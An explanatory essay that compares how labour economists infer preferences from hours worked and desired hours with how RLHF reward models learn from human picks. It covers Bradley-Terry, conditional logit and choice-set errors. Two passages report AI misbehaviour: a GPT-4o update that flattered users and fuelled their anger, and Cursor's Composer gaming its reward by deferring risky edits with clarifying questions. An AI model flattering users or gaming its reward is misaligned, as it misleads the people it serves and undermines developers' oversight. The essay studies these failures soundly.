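# What the gap between hours worked and hours wanted teaches about learning preferences from human feedback

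## Hours worked, hours wanted and how AI learns from human feedback

Labour economists and AI developers both have to infer what people want from records of what they did or said. Working time is one of the oldest examples in economics. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) reports that full-time workers in Germany worked an average of 42.74 hours a week in 2019, but said they would choose 37.48 if their income changed with their hours. Either figure could be read as a measure of what these workers want.

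Either hours worked or hours wanted could be taken as the workers' real preference. The workers took the jobs with longer hours and stayed, and someone who badly wanted a shorter week might have looked for one. But most jobs come with a set schedule, so the longer hours may show only what employers offered. In the survey, workers could say directly how many hours they wanted, but they didn't have to work the hours they gave.

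Companies that train AI systems on human feedback face the same difficulty with different records. A developer may have millions of choices between two answers, logs of who kept using the product, thumbs-up clicks and written instructions from users, and these can conflict.

Actual hours are the weekly hours a person usually works. Desired hours are the weekly hours the person would choose if pay changed in proportion to hours. The hours gap is desired hours minus actual hours, so it is negative for the overworked, who want fewer hours than they work, and positive for the underworked, who want more. Economists call a preference revealed if they infer it from what someone chooses, such as the hours they work, and stated if they infer it from what someone says, such as a survey answer about desired hours.

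### The textbook worker

The standard model of labour supply assumes that a person likes what money buys and dislikes giving up free time. Pencavel (2015), in *Whose Preferences Are Revealed in Hours of Work?*, writes the person's utility, a number for how highly they rank a situation, as U(Q, H), where Q is consumption and H is hours of work. The worker can spend the wage times hours plus any other income. Pencavel objects that employers' preferences also shape recorded hours.

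The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the extra earnings that would just compensate a worker for one more hour of work. It normally rises as the working day gets longer, because free time becomes scarcer. While the MRS is below the wage, another hour pays more than enough to compensate the worker, but once it is above the wage, the worker would be better off working an hour less. A worker who is free to choose therefore works until the MRS equals the wage.

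The CORE Econ textbook unit *Doing the best you can* works through this with the example of Karim, who earns 30 euros an hour. His utility is (t − 6)² × (c − 45), where t is his free time in hours per day and c is his daily spending in euros, and he can spend 30 × (24 − t). His marginal rate of substitution (MRS), the spending he would give up for one more hour of free time, is 2(c − 45)/(t − 6). If he works twelve hours a day, his MRS is 105 euros, so he would gladly give up 30 euros to work an hour less. If he works about two hours, it is roughly 2 euros, so he would gladly work more. His MRS equals his wage at seven hours of work and 210 euros of spending, so he chooses that combination.

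Now suppose the only jobs on offer at Karim's wage have a nine-hour day or a four-hour day. The nine-hour job gives him a utility of 18,225 and the four-hour job 14,700, so he takes the nine-hour job, though seven hours would have given him 19,965. At nine hours his MRS is 50 euros, well above the 30 he earns an hour. If surveyed, he would say he wants to work two hours less a day. An economist who saw only the nine hours and assumed he had chosen them freely would put his MRS at 30 euros and conclude that Karim minds long days much less than he does.

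Karim faces what economists call an hours constraint, a limit, usually set by the employer, that stops a worker from choosing hours freely at the current wage. The economist's error is a case of misspecification, a false assumption in the model used to infer preferences from behaviour. The record that Karim chose nine hours was accurate.

In the textbook model, a worker who freely chooses their hours has an hours gap of zero. A gap in real data therefore means that part of the model does not hold. The worker faces a constraint, has made a mistake, or has answered a different question from the one on the survey. Jarosch and colleagues treat the survey answer as the solution to a problem like Karim's at the worker's current wage. On that reading, desired hours are a better guide to the worker's preferences than actual hours. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about what people are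 thinking when they answer, just as free choice is an assumption about what happens when they take a job.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that score well on a model of human judgments. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) describes the usual procedure.

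The developer starts with a language model that already answers questions and has it write two responses to the same prompt. In one of Lambert's example prompts, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through. A rater, a person whose judgments of AI outputs go into training or evaluation, reads both and picks one.

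After collecting many such picks, the developer trains a reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer. This is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. The developer adjusts it until the responses raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they didn't pick.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the AI system then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and hard optimisation exposes its errors. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which made this method standard, used about 10,000 examples for the initial instruction training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model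 and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

Some of the information raters provide never reaches the reward model. In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before they trained the reward model.

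### One formula in two fields

To get from picks to scores, the developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. With equal scores the chance is one half.

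Labour economists have a formula of their own for choices among jobs with different hours. They suppose that each option has a value v, which depends on things they can measure such as income and free time, plus a random term for everything they cannot measure. The worker takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme value distribution, the chance that the worker takes option j is

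P(j) = exp(v_j) / (sum of exp(v_k) over every option k in the choice set)

The choice set is the list of options the person could actually have picked. This model is the conditional logit, which McFadden set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). With only two options in the choice set, the sum in the denominator has two terms, and replacing v with r gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

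Akay, Bargain and Jara (2017), in *‘Fair’ Welfare Comparisons with Heterogeneous Tastes*, estimated people's preferences between income and working time from 4,560 yearly observations on single people in Britain between 1996 and 2005. They divided working time into discrete options and calculated each person's income after taxes and benefits at every option. Then they looked for the utility function that made the hours people actually worked most probable. Developers fit a reward model in the same way, using people's choices between responses instead of their working hours.

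The match extends to the details. *From Weights to Words* (2026) builds a preference model in which the utility of a response is a weighted sum of its features. *The MDC Procedure*, a manual page for the SAS statistics package, gives the conditional logit in the same form. Only the features differ. A typical labour study uses hours and income, while the AI model uses the numerical output of a language encoder. The training target is also the same. Developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the picked response, which is the conditional logit's log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

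Research on working hours and research on AI feedback use the same likelihood, so a mathematical result about what it recovers from choices holds in both. They also share its assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four for Bradley-Terry: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and individual raters have no effects of their own. Both the guide and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, say that real data often violate such assumptions.

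The predicted picks depend only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same picks as scores of 2 and 1. A rater who finds both responses excellent can therefore leave the same record as one who finds both useless. Likewise, a worker choosing between two bad jobs can leave the same record as one choosing between two good jobs.

A less obvious assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Suppose a worker chooses a 40-hour job over a 20-hour job two-thirds of the time. Add a 41-hour job that is just as attractive as the 40-hour one. The conditional logit gives each of the long jobs a 40% chance and cuts the short job from 33% to 20%. But the 41-hour job is nearly identical to the 40-hour job, so it should take most of its share from that job. Wise and Hausman (1978), in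 *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it.

When raters see only two responses, no third option can cause this trouble directly. But the formula still links the results across pairs. If raters prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by four to one. Real raters may not, particularly if they judge A against B on accuracy and B against C on tone.

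The assumption about raters is most harmful when people differ. Suppose 60 of every 100 people slightly prefer response A, and the other 40 badly need response B. A model fitted to their pooled choices ranks A first because A wins more often, even if the average benefit from B is far larger. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises the general result, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. When preferences depend on a context that the learner does not observe, and every pair is equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their average chance of winning rather than by expected utility. Labour economists reduce the problem by letting tastes vary with what they know about each person. Akay and colleagues, for example, allowed for gender, age, education, young children and two personality traits.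 A standard reward model instead gives each response a single score for all raters.

Although the two models share a formula, the estimates from an hours model are easier to interpret because one of its features is money. If an extra euro adds 0.01 to the value of a job and an extra hour takes away 0.30, the worker needs 30 euros to make up for an extra hour, and the economist can compare that figure with the wage. In a reward model, a score difference of 1 means a 73% chance of winning a comparison, but the data provide no way to convert that difference into a benefit to anyone.

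Labour economists and AI developers also model preferences for different purposes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where researchers try to recover preferences and constraints from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where they try to find actions that earn a high reward. A labour economist with the wrong utility function publishes a wrong estimate, whereas a developer with the wrong reward model goes on to train a system to maximise its reward.

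### Behaviour and reports

AI developers collect two kinds of feedback, which correspond to hours worked and hours wanted. The first is behaviour, a record of what a person did, and the second is reports, in which a person says what they want or how satisfied they are.

| AI feedback | Kind | Nearest equivalent in labour data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick between two responses | Behaviour, with a reservation | Choice between two job offers |
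| Continued use of a product | Behaviour | Staying in a job |
| Edit or suggestion that a user accepts and keeps | Behaviour | Accepting a job and its hours |
| Survey answer, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Report | Job satisfaction score |
| Custom instructions (standing directions a user writes for the system) | Report | Statement of desired hours |
| Reasons for a judgment | Report | Reasons for wanting shorter hours |

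A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a statement, because the button exists to let people rate an answer. These ratings are easy to misclassify as behavior, since pressing a button is an action and companies log it alongside clicks and page views.

The reservation about pairwise picks matters more, because RLHF depends on them. A rater chooses between two options but doesn't live with the consequences. When Karim takes the nine-hour job, he works the nine hours. The rater who picks the warmer reply about the presentation has no presentation tomorrow and will never find out whether the advice helped. In this respect, the pick resembles a survey answer about which of two jobs a person would take. The rater is also usually at work, with guidelines from the company that pays for the picks, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow those guidelines or their own values.

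A pick can be more of a choice or more of a report, depending on who makes it. ChatGPT sometimes shows ordinary users two replies to a question they asked and asks which is better. These users have the problem themselves and will probably act on one of the replies, so their picks are closer to a worker's choice of job. Lambert mentions a related question, which he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. A prompt's author knows what the question was for, but may also reward flattery. A developer who pools picks from users and paid raters in one dataset treats both as meaning the same thing, and nothing in the formula shows that they differ.

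### What developers train on now

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides what follows a language model's initial training into three kinds of training: imitation of good answers, preference tuning (where RLHF is used), and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The published recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million examples for imitation, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Training on those last prompts involves almost no judgment about what people want, so the work-hours comparison is of little use there.

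Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the AI system directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. The standard version still makes the same assumption, because it relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

AI judges now supply many of the preferences that people once supplied. Lambert reports that these synthetic preferences work about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and synthetic preferences in the newest systems is not public. Human data remains expensive. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs around 500,000 dollars and delivers weekly batches over six weeks.

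Some companies train on what users do. Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day for these suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a basic reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the system shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the system should show one only when p is above 0.25. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is good evidence of fewer unwelcome interruptions but weaker evidence about the quality of the code, because a programmer can accept a line quickly and regret it later. Checking a little later whether programmers kept the code helps with this. GitHub, for instance, counts the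 characters that programmers accept and keep, and its *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase for a new model.

Other companies combine users' behaviour with their reports, but the two can both mislead at the same time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a trial with a small number of users before the launch, thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns all seemed favourable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway and began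 to withdraw it three days later.

Training on feedback also changes the system whose behavior prompts the feedback. A study of working hours has no close parallel, because German workers do not change their hours when an economist fits a curve to them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' reactions to Cursor's coding agent, Composer, into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalized for code it did not write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions. The rate of editing fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

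## How limited options distort choices of jobs and of AI responses

Anyone who sees a worker take a job can conclude that the worker preferred it to the alternatives. To conclude anything more, they have to know what the alternatives were.

Suppose a worker earns 20 dollars an hour and has a weekly utility, in dollars, of 20h − (c/2)h², where h is weekly hours. The first term is pay. The second is the dollar value the worker puts on effort and lost free time, and c sets how fast it grows. One more hour adds 20 dollars to the first term and about c × h, the worker's MRS, to the second. The two amounts are equal at 20/c hours, which is the best week for the worker. With c = 0.625, the worker wants 32 hours.

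The worker can choose only between a 40-hour job and no job. The worker takes the job because it gives a utility of 300 and no job gives zero, even though working 32 hours would give 320.

An analyst who assumes the worker chose freely sets 20/c equal to 40, infers that c is 0.5 and reports that the worker wants 40 hours. This puts the hours gap at zero, when it is actually −8. An analyst who knows that the only options were 40 hours and no job learns only that the worker preferred the job. That means 800 − 800c is at least zero, so c is at most 1, which gives a lower bound of 20 on desired hours.

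More data of the same kind would not narrow the range of possible ideal hours. Workers whose ideal weeks are anywhere from 20 to 60 hours would all accept this offer, and all would appear in the records as working 40. Even that range depends on the formula for utility. Without the formula, the analyst knows only that the worker would rather have this job than none.

### Evidence that hours come with the job

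Real workers can usually look for another employer, and if looking were easy enough, they could choose their hours by choosing their job. Altonji and Paxson (1986), in *Job Characteristics and Hours of Work*, tested this by comparing changes in hours for people who stay in their jobs and people who move. If workers can set their hours without changing jobs, hours should change about as much for those who stay as for those who move. If hours are tied to the job, the large changes should happen when people move.

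They used 1968 to 1981 data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that interviewed the same people every year in that period. They measured changes in the logarithm of hours, which are roughly percentage changes. Over three-year intervals, the variance of the change in men's weekly hours was 0.106 for those who had changed jobs and 0.036 for those who had not. For unmarried women the figures were 0.178 and 0.046. In most of their other comparisons, the variance was also two to four times as large for people who had changed jobs.

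Errors in reported hours probably make these ratios too low, because they add the same noise to both groups. For some hourly-paid men, Altonji and Paxson could calculate annual hours in two ways. When they used only the variation that the two measures shared, the variance was more than six times as large for men who changed jobs as for men who did not.

The pattern could still arise if workers moved freely to whichever employer offered the hours they wanted. Altonji and Paxson therefore separated people who quit from people who were laid off. A layoff does not usually mean that the worker wants different hours, so if moving were easy, laid-off workers should find jobs with about the same hours as before. But men's weekly hours changed about as much after layoffs as after quits, and much more than the hours of men who stayed in their jobs.

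It is harder to tell whether employers set the hours. A new job may bring a longer commute or more pleasant work, which may change how many hours the worker wants. Altonji and Paxson adjusted for wages, occupation and union membership and, in a smaller survey of 280 men, for seventeen job features, including commuting time and required effort. Hours still varied more for workers who changed jobs than for those who stayed. But the data lacked many relevant features, and they say their results do not rule out changes in desired hours as the explanation.

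Altonji and Paxson's later work deals with part of this problem by starting from changes in the worker. Suppose a woman's circumstances change and she wants to work less. If she can set her own hours, they should fall by about the same amount whether or not she also changes jobs. *Labor Supply, Hours Constraints, and Job Mobility* (Altonji and Paxson, 1992) found that for married women, many such changes in circumstances had much larger effects on hours when the job changed too. *Labor Supply Preferences, Hours Constraints, and Hours-Wage Trade-Offs* (Altonji and Paxson, 1988) studied people who quit for new jobs and found support for the view that workers accept unattractive hours only for a larger wage gain. More recently, *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024) used administrative records from Washington State and found that workers have limited discretion over their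 hours at a given employer.

### What the constraints do to estimates

If employers' requirements made some people work more than they wanted and others less, at random, a large enough sample might still give the right average. Kahn and Lang (1988), in *The Effects of Hours Constraints on Labor Supply Estimates*, tested whether the errors cancel out in this way. They used a 1985 Canadian survey that explained at length that pay would change in proportion to hours, then asked workers how many hours they wanted. Just over half wanted a different number from the one they worked, and more than two-thirds of those wanted more.

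Kahn and Lang then estimated how hours respond to wages, once with actual hours and once with desired hours. Among non-union men, a 10% higher wage went with actual hours about 0.5% longer but desired hours about 0.5% shorter. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero, but they differed significantly from each other. Kahn and Lang had expected the opposite bias, with actual hours responding less, because workers on fixed schedules cannot adjust them. But low-paid men more often wanted hours they could not get, so better-paid men's longer hours may partly reflect what employers offered rather than a greater willingness to work.

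The published version, *The Effect of Hours Constraints on Labor Supply Estimates* (1991), also reports an upward bias. Kahn and Lang consider the consequences for research fairly modest, since the bias in the elasticity (the percentage change in hours for each 1% change in the wage) was only about 0.05 to 0.1. The wage data were also poor, because the survey recorded income in broad brackets and the researchers had to divide it by hours to get a wage. Still, the direction of the bias surprised people who knew the subject well, which is a reason not to assume that constraints only make an estimate less precise.

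The survey also shows that limited options can affect the preferences people report. Some respondents said they did not want shorter hours because their job did not allow them. Kahn and Lang could not tell what these people would have chosen, so they dropped roughly an eighth of the sample.

Another approach is to model the limited options directly. In Dickens and Lundberg's *Hours Restrictions and Labor Supply* (1985), each worker receives a limited number of job offers, each with fixed hours, and picks one. The model estimates workers' preferences together with the number of offers and their hours. As the number of offers grows without limit, the model becomes the textbook one, in which workers choose their hours freely. However, researchers don't observe the rejected offers, so their estimates of what workers were offered depend on assumptions about how employers make offers.

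### Choice set misspecification

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when an AI system is wrong about the options a person had. In its opening example, a shopper notices only the flashy wrapping on an expensive packet of peanuts and buys it, missing a cheaper packet nearby that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

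Their robot uses the conditional logit, with an added parameter for how reliably people pick the best option. The formula depends on the whole choice set, so a robot that assumes the wrong set draws the wrong inference even if the rest of its model is right.

The researchers tested this in simulations on four small grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person picked the best route from one list, while the robot assumed a different list. The robot inferred how much the person cared about avoiding lava and saving time, and then planned its own route. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong list instead of the right one. It can be negative, because the wrong list sometimes leads by luck to a better guess. The researchers ran 24 trials for each type of error.

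| Type of error (paper's label) | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves out real options (A1) | Yes | 0.04 |
| Robot adds unavailable options (A2) | Yes | −0.04 |
| Robot does both (A3) | Yes | −0.001 |
| Robot adds unavailable options (B2) | No | 0.228 |
| Robot does both (B3) | No | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, the errors did little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. Even in the worst row, the median regret was zero, and a few very large regrets, one of nearly 25, produced the high average.

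The 32-hour worker shows how such disasters happen. Suppose an analyst believes the worker could have had 32, 36 or 40 hours, when the only alternative to 40 was no job. The worker likes 32 hours best and 40 least, but takes 40. Using the quadratic formula, the analyst concludes that 40 is best and 32 worst, the reverse of the truth. If the analyst's list had also included unemployment, the analyst would still have ranked the three schedules wrongly, but would have learned correctly that the worker prefers 40 hours to no job.

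The same thing happened on the grids. In one trial the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad route and included shorter routes with less lava than the chosen one, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because that makes reversals, the worst kind of error, less likely. This is sensible advice, but the estimate can still be wrong. An analyst who assumes the 32-hour worker was free to choose any hours has assumed the largest possible choice set, and still gets the worker's desired hours wrong by eight.

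The experiments used toy worlds and mostly random lists, so the results are weak evidence of how common each error is in practice. Later work has studied errors that could occur in real data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that in specially constructed cases, a slightly wrong model of a person's behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people should usually give better estimates of the reward.

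*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examines menus that depend on who is choosing. In its toy example, cat people and dog people tend to see different menus, and some menus include a fish. An analyst who compares the menus may think that the fish changed people's taste for cats and dogs, when the menus went to different people. Pooling everyone's choices avoids this mistake if everyone has the same chance of seeing each menu, or if everyone has the same preferences. Kahn and Lang's results suggest that neither condition holds for working hours, since low-paid workers seem to want longer hours and to have less access to them.

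### When both responses are poor

RLHF developers don't have to guess which options a rater rejected, as labour economists do with job offers, because the developers' own system wrote both responses. But they go wrong if they treat the preferred response as an example of what people want.

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, and both responses give a dangerous dose. One is clear and confident, the other is muddled, and the rater picks the clear one. Because the rater had to pick one of the two, the choice shows only that the clear response did better than the muddled one, not that it is good or even better than no response. The 32-hour worker's choice reveals more, since the worker at least preferred the job to having none.

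A rater may also pick the worse of two bad responses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on AI in medicine, notes that a forced choice combines several criteria into one answer. A response can win because it is well structured or sounds confident, even if it is less accurate or less safe than the other. Training on such picks could make a system more persuasive without making its medical advice more reliable.

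Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may split evenly between two responses because the two are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a pick depend on the true difference in quality multiplied by the rater's attention to it, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. Picks alone are not enough to separate the effects of quality, attention and habit.

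Uneven attention can even cause the wrong response to rank first. Suppose raters pick A over B 52% of the time and A over C 52% of the time, because A's advantage is hard to see. They pick B over C 62% of the time, because C's faults are obvious. A wins a majority against both B and C, but if each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 55% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 52%. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems, Xing found more of this kind of circular inconsistency than chance would produce. That fits the theory, though people who care about different things could also produce it.

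A different kind of reward model might not solve the problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention and found a case in which adjusting the inferred reward could not reproduce the driver's behaviour, because the model did not account for what the driver had noticed.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters if developers train on the better of two poor responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained two language models on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had scored well, and separately on 2,000 pairs in which both had scored badly. One model's length-corrected win rate in test comparisons was 2.7% after training on the good pairs and 2.9% after training on the bad ones. The other model's was 4.2% and 3.3%. The paper concludes that absolute quality matters much less than the difference in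 quality within a pair. But the two responses in each of these pairs had identical scores, so there was little to learn from either set.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) sampled many responses to each prompt and found that better-written prompts improved both the best and the worst responses. If a poor prompt almost never produces a strong response, raters will almost never get to pick one, and direct preference optimization will receive little direct signal to make strong responses more likely. People who write vague prompts may also see worse pairs of responses than people who write careful ones. A developer who pools both groups' picks could then face the cat-and-dog problem, because the groups may also want different things.

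### Changing the menu on purpose

One solution is to offer workers choices that reveal more about their preferences. Under the quadratic formula, a worker picks whichever option is closer to the ideal. If an experimenter offers the worker who wants 32 hours a choice of 20 or 40 at the usual wage, the worker takes 40, which shows that desired hours are at least 30. Offered 30 or 40, the worker takes 30, so desired hours are at most 35. These two extra choices narrow the range for desired hours from "at least 20" to between 30 and 35.

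Changing the pay is another way to estimate c. This worker would accept a 40-hour job at 13 dollars an hour but refuse it at 12. This puts c between 0.60 and 0.65, and desired hours at the original wage between about 31 and 33.

Mas and Pallais (2017) did this with real job applicants in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*. In 2016 they advertised in 68 American metropolitan areas to hire staff for a national telephone survey centre. During the application, about 7,000 people read descriptions of two jobs and said which they would choose if both were available. In the main comparisons, one job was a standard 40-hour week in an office, Monday to Friday from nine to five, and the other had a different arrangement, such as the option to work from home.

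The researchers randomly varied the difference in hourly pay, from nothing to five dollars in either direction, so that good arrangements would not tend to come with good wages. In ordinary data they often do. In a national survey that Mas and Pallais analysed, workers who could vary when they started and finished earned about 6% more than similar workers who could not. If that gap measured how workers value flexibility, it would mean that employers have to pay people to put up with it.

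The average applicant would give up $1.33 an hour, about 8% of pay, for the option to work from home, and $3.41, or 20%, to avoid a schedule that the employer set a week in advance and that could include evenings and weekends. A flexible schedule was worth only 48 cents an hour on average. Being able to choose any number of hours up to 40 was worth −22 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Applicants differed widely, though, and a quarter would give up at least 14% of their pay to be able to work from home.

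Mas and Pallais varied hours directly and found that 40 hours a week was close to ideal for their applicants at the wages offered, which is surprising if one thinks employers impose the 40-hour week. The typical applicant would take a 40-hour job at 10 dollars an hour over a 20-hour job at 16 dollars an hour. The longer job pays 80 dollars more a week for 20 more hours, so this applicant needs only about 4 dollars for each extra hour. Between 40 and 50 hours, the figure rises to about 20 dollars. Limited options therefore do not always distort choices, because they may suit the people choosing. However, these applicants were seeking call-centre work and 61% were unemployed, so their position was very different from that of the German full-time workers who wanted shorter weeks.

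The choices were also partly hypothetical. Applicants were told that their answers would not affect hiring, and the jobs eventually available were more flexible than most of the descriptions. But applicants had a reason to take the question seriously, and similar questions in a national survey gave a similar value for flexible schedules.

About a quarter of applicants seem not to have paid attention, even with only two short job descriptions to read. Mas and Pallais showed some people a job marked as unavailable and told them to pick the other, but 13% picked the unavailable job. The estimate of a quarter assumes that inattentive people choose at random, so only half of them pick the wrong job. Mas and Pallais estimated the error rate in each comparison and corrected for it. With an error rate of 14.5%, for example, an observed 60% share for one job becomes about 64%.

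Developers can run similar experiments more cheaply, because generating another response costs far less than creating another job. Several recent papers treat choosing which pairs of responses to compare as a problem of experimental design. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a method for choosing in advance which pairs raters see, and how often, based on how much their answers are expected to improve the final system. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) prioritises pairs that seem nearly tied, because raters' answers to those are the hardest to predict.

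*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that efficient learning also depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. If raters compare good responses only with good ones and poor responses only with poor ones, a developer can't tell from their picks how far apart the two groups are. The developer could fix this by pairing some poor responses with a strong one, perhaps written by an expert. Letting raters reject both responses would also help, much as the option of no job puts a bound on the 32-hour worker's preferences.

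Some methods collect this information and then discard it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of selecting pairs of responses, using an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one, and the training example has the same form whether the averages were 5 and 4 or 2 and 1.

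Mas and Pallais's experiment was so informative because every choice involved pay, which let them value working from home at 1.33 dollars an hour. No recent design for AI feedback has quite this kind of price. A developer could come closer by randomly making users wait longer for one of two responses and measuring how long a wait they accept for the better one. This would work only for users who need the answer, since a paid rater loses nothing by waiting.

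Mas and Pallais's correction for inattention is also harder to copy. Simple attention checks will understate the problem, because a rater who notices an instruction not to pick a response may still miss a subtle factual error. In Xing's model, if a rater pays half as much attention to a difference, the developer needs four times as many picks to detect it. A developer who concentrates on near-ties could therefore end up spending most of the budget on differences that raters cannot see. To check for this, the developer could give a random group of raters more time and the relevant source documents. If their picks are no longer evenly split, the responses were not tied.

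## How employers, colleagues and instructions shape recorded choices

Employers care about hours too. A factory may need its whole crew at the same time, and a firm that has spent months training each recruit wants each of them to work long hours. If an economist plots workers' hours against their wages, the pattern may reflect what workers want, what employers want or both.

### Two equations for the same data

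Pencavel sets out the problem with two equations. One gives the hours a worker would choose:

H = f(p, w, y)

Here p is the price of consumer goods, w is the hourly wage and y is income from other sources, such as savings. A higher wage makes each hour of work pay more, which favours longer hours (the substitution effect), but it also makes the worker richer and able to afford more free time (the income effect). Hours can therefore rise or fall with the wage.

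The other equation gives the hours an employer would choose for each worker:

H = g(q, w, v, r)

Here q is the price of the firm's product, v is the cost of employing each person regardless of hours, and r is the price of other inputs. In this equation, a higher wage makes the employer want fewer hours from each worker.

Both equations link hours (H) to the wage (w). If better-paid people work slightly shorter weeks, they may be choosing more free time because they can afford it, or their employers may be limiting their hours because their labour is expensive. Data on hours and wages alone cannot show which equation produced the pattern, which economists call an identification problem.

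In 1957, the economist H. Gregg Lewis assumed that a typical employer cares about the total hours of the whole workforce and lets each worker decide how many to supply. If so, the hours people work at different wages reveal their preferences. Between 1890 and 1930, hourly pay in American manufacturing rose and the working week shrank. When Pencavel fits a line to those years, a 1% higher real wage goes with about 0.27% fewer hours. On Lewis's assumption, this means the income effect outweighed the substitution effect, and workers took part of their rising pay as free time.

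Marvin Kosters, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, where Lewis taught, then used the same idea to explain why some people work longer hours than others in the same year. Later researchers routinely called a regression of hours on wages "labor supply". Pencavel includes himself in the criticism, since he titled his own 1986 survey of the field "Labor Supply of Men".

### How employers' costs affect hours

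In 1969 Lewis amended his model to account for hiring and training costs, which are the same whether a recruit works long or short weeks. An employer gains by spreading these costs over more hours, and so will pay a higher wage for longer weeks.

The worker in the earlier example would choose 32 hours at 20 dollars an hour. Suppose each employee costs a firm 100 dollars a week in recruitment and training. That is about 3.12 dollars an hour over a 32-hour week but 2.50 over a 40-hour week, so the firm can pay about 62 cents more an hour for the longer week and be no worse off. If it offers both jobs, the worker takes the 40-hour one, because its utility is 325, compared with 320 for the 32-hour job.

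This worker had a real choice and picked the better job, but the extra eight hours come from the firm's training costs. An economist who assumed that the worker could choose any hours at the higher wage would estimate c, which measures how fast the cost of effort grows, at about 0.52 instead of 0.625. If a survey asked how many hours the worker would choose at the current wage, the worker would answer 33, an hours gap of −7. So an hours gap does not prove that a shorter job was unavailable, because the shorter job may pay less per hour.

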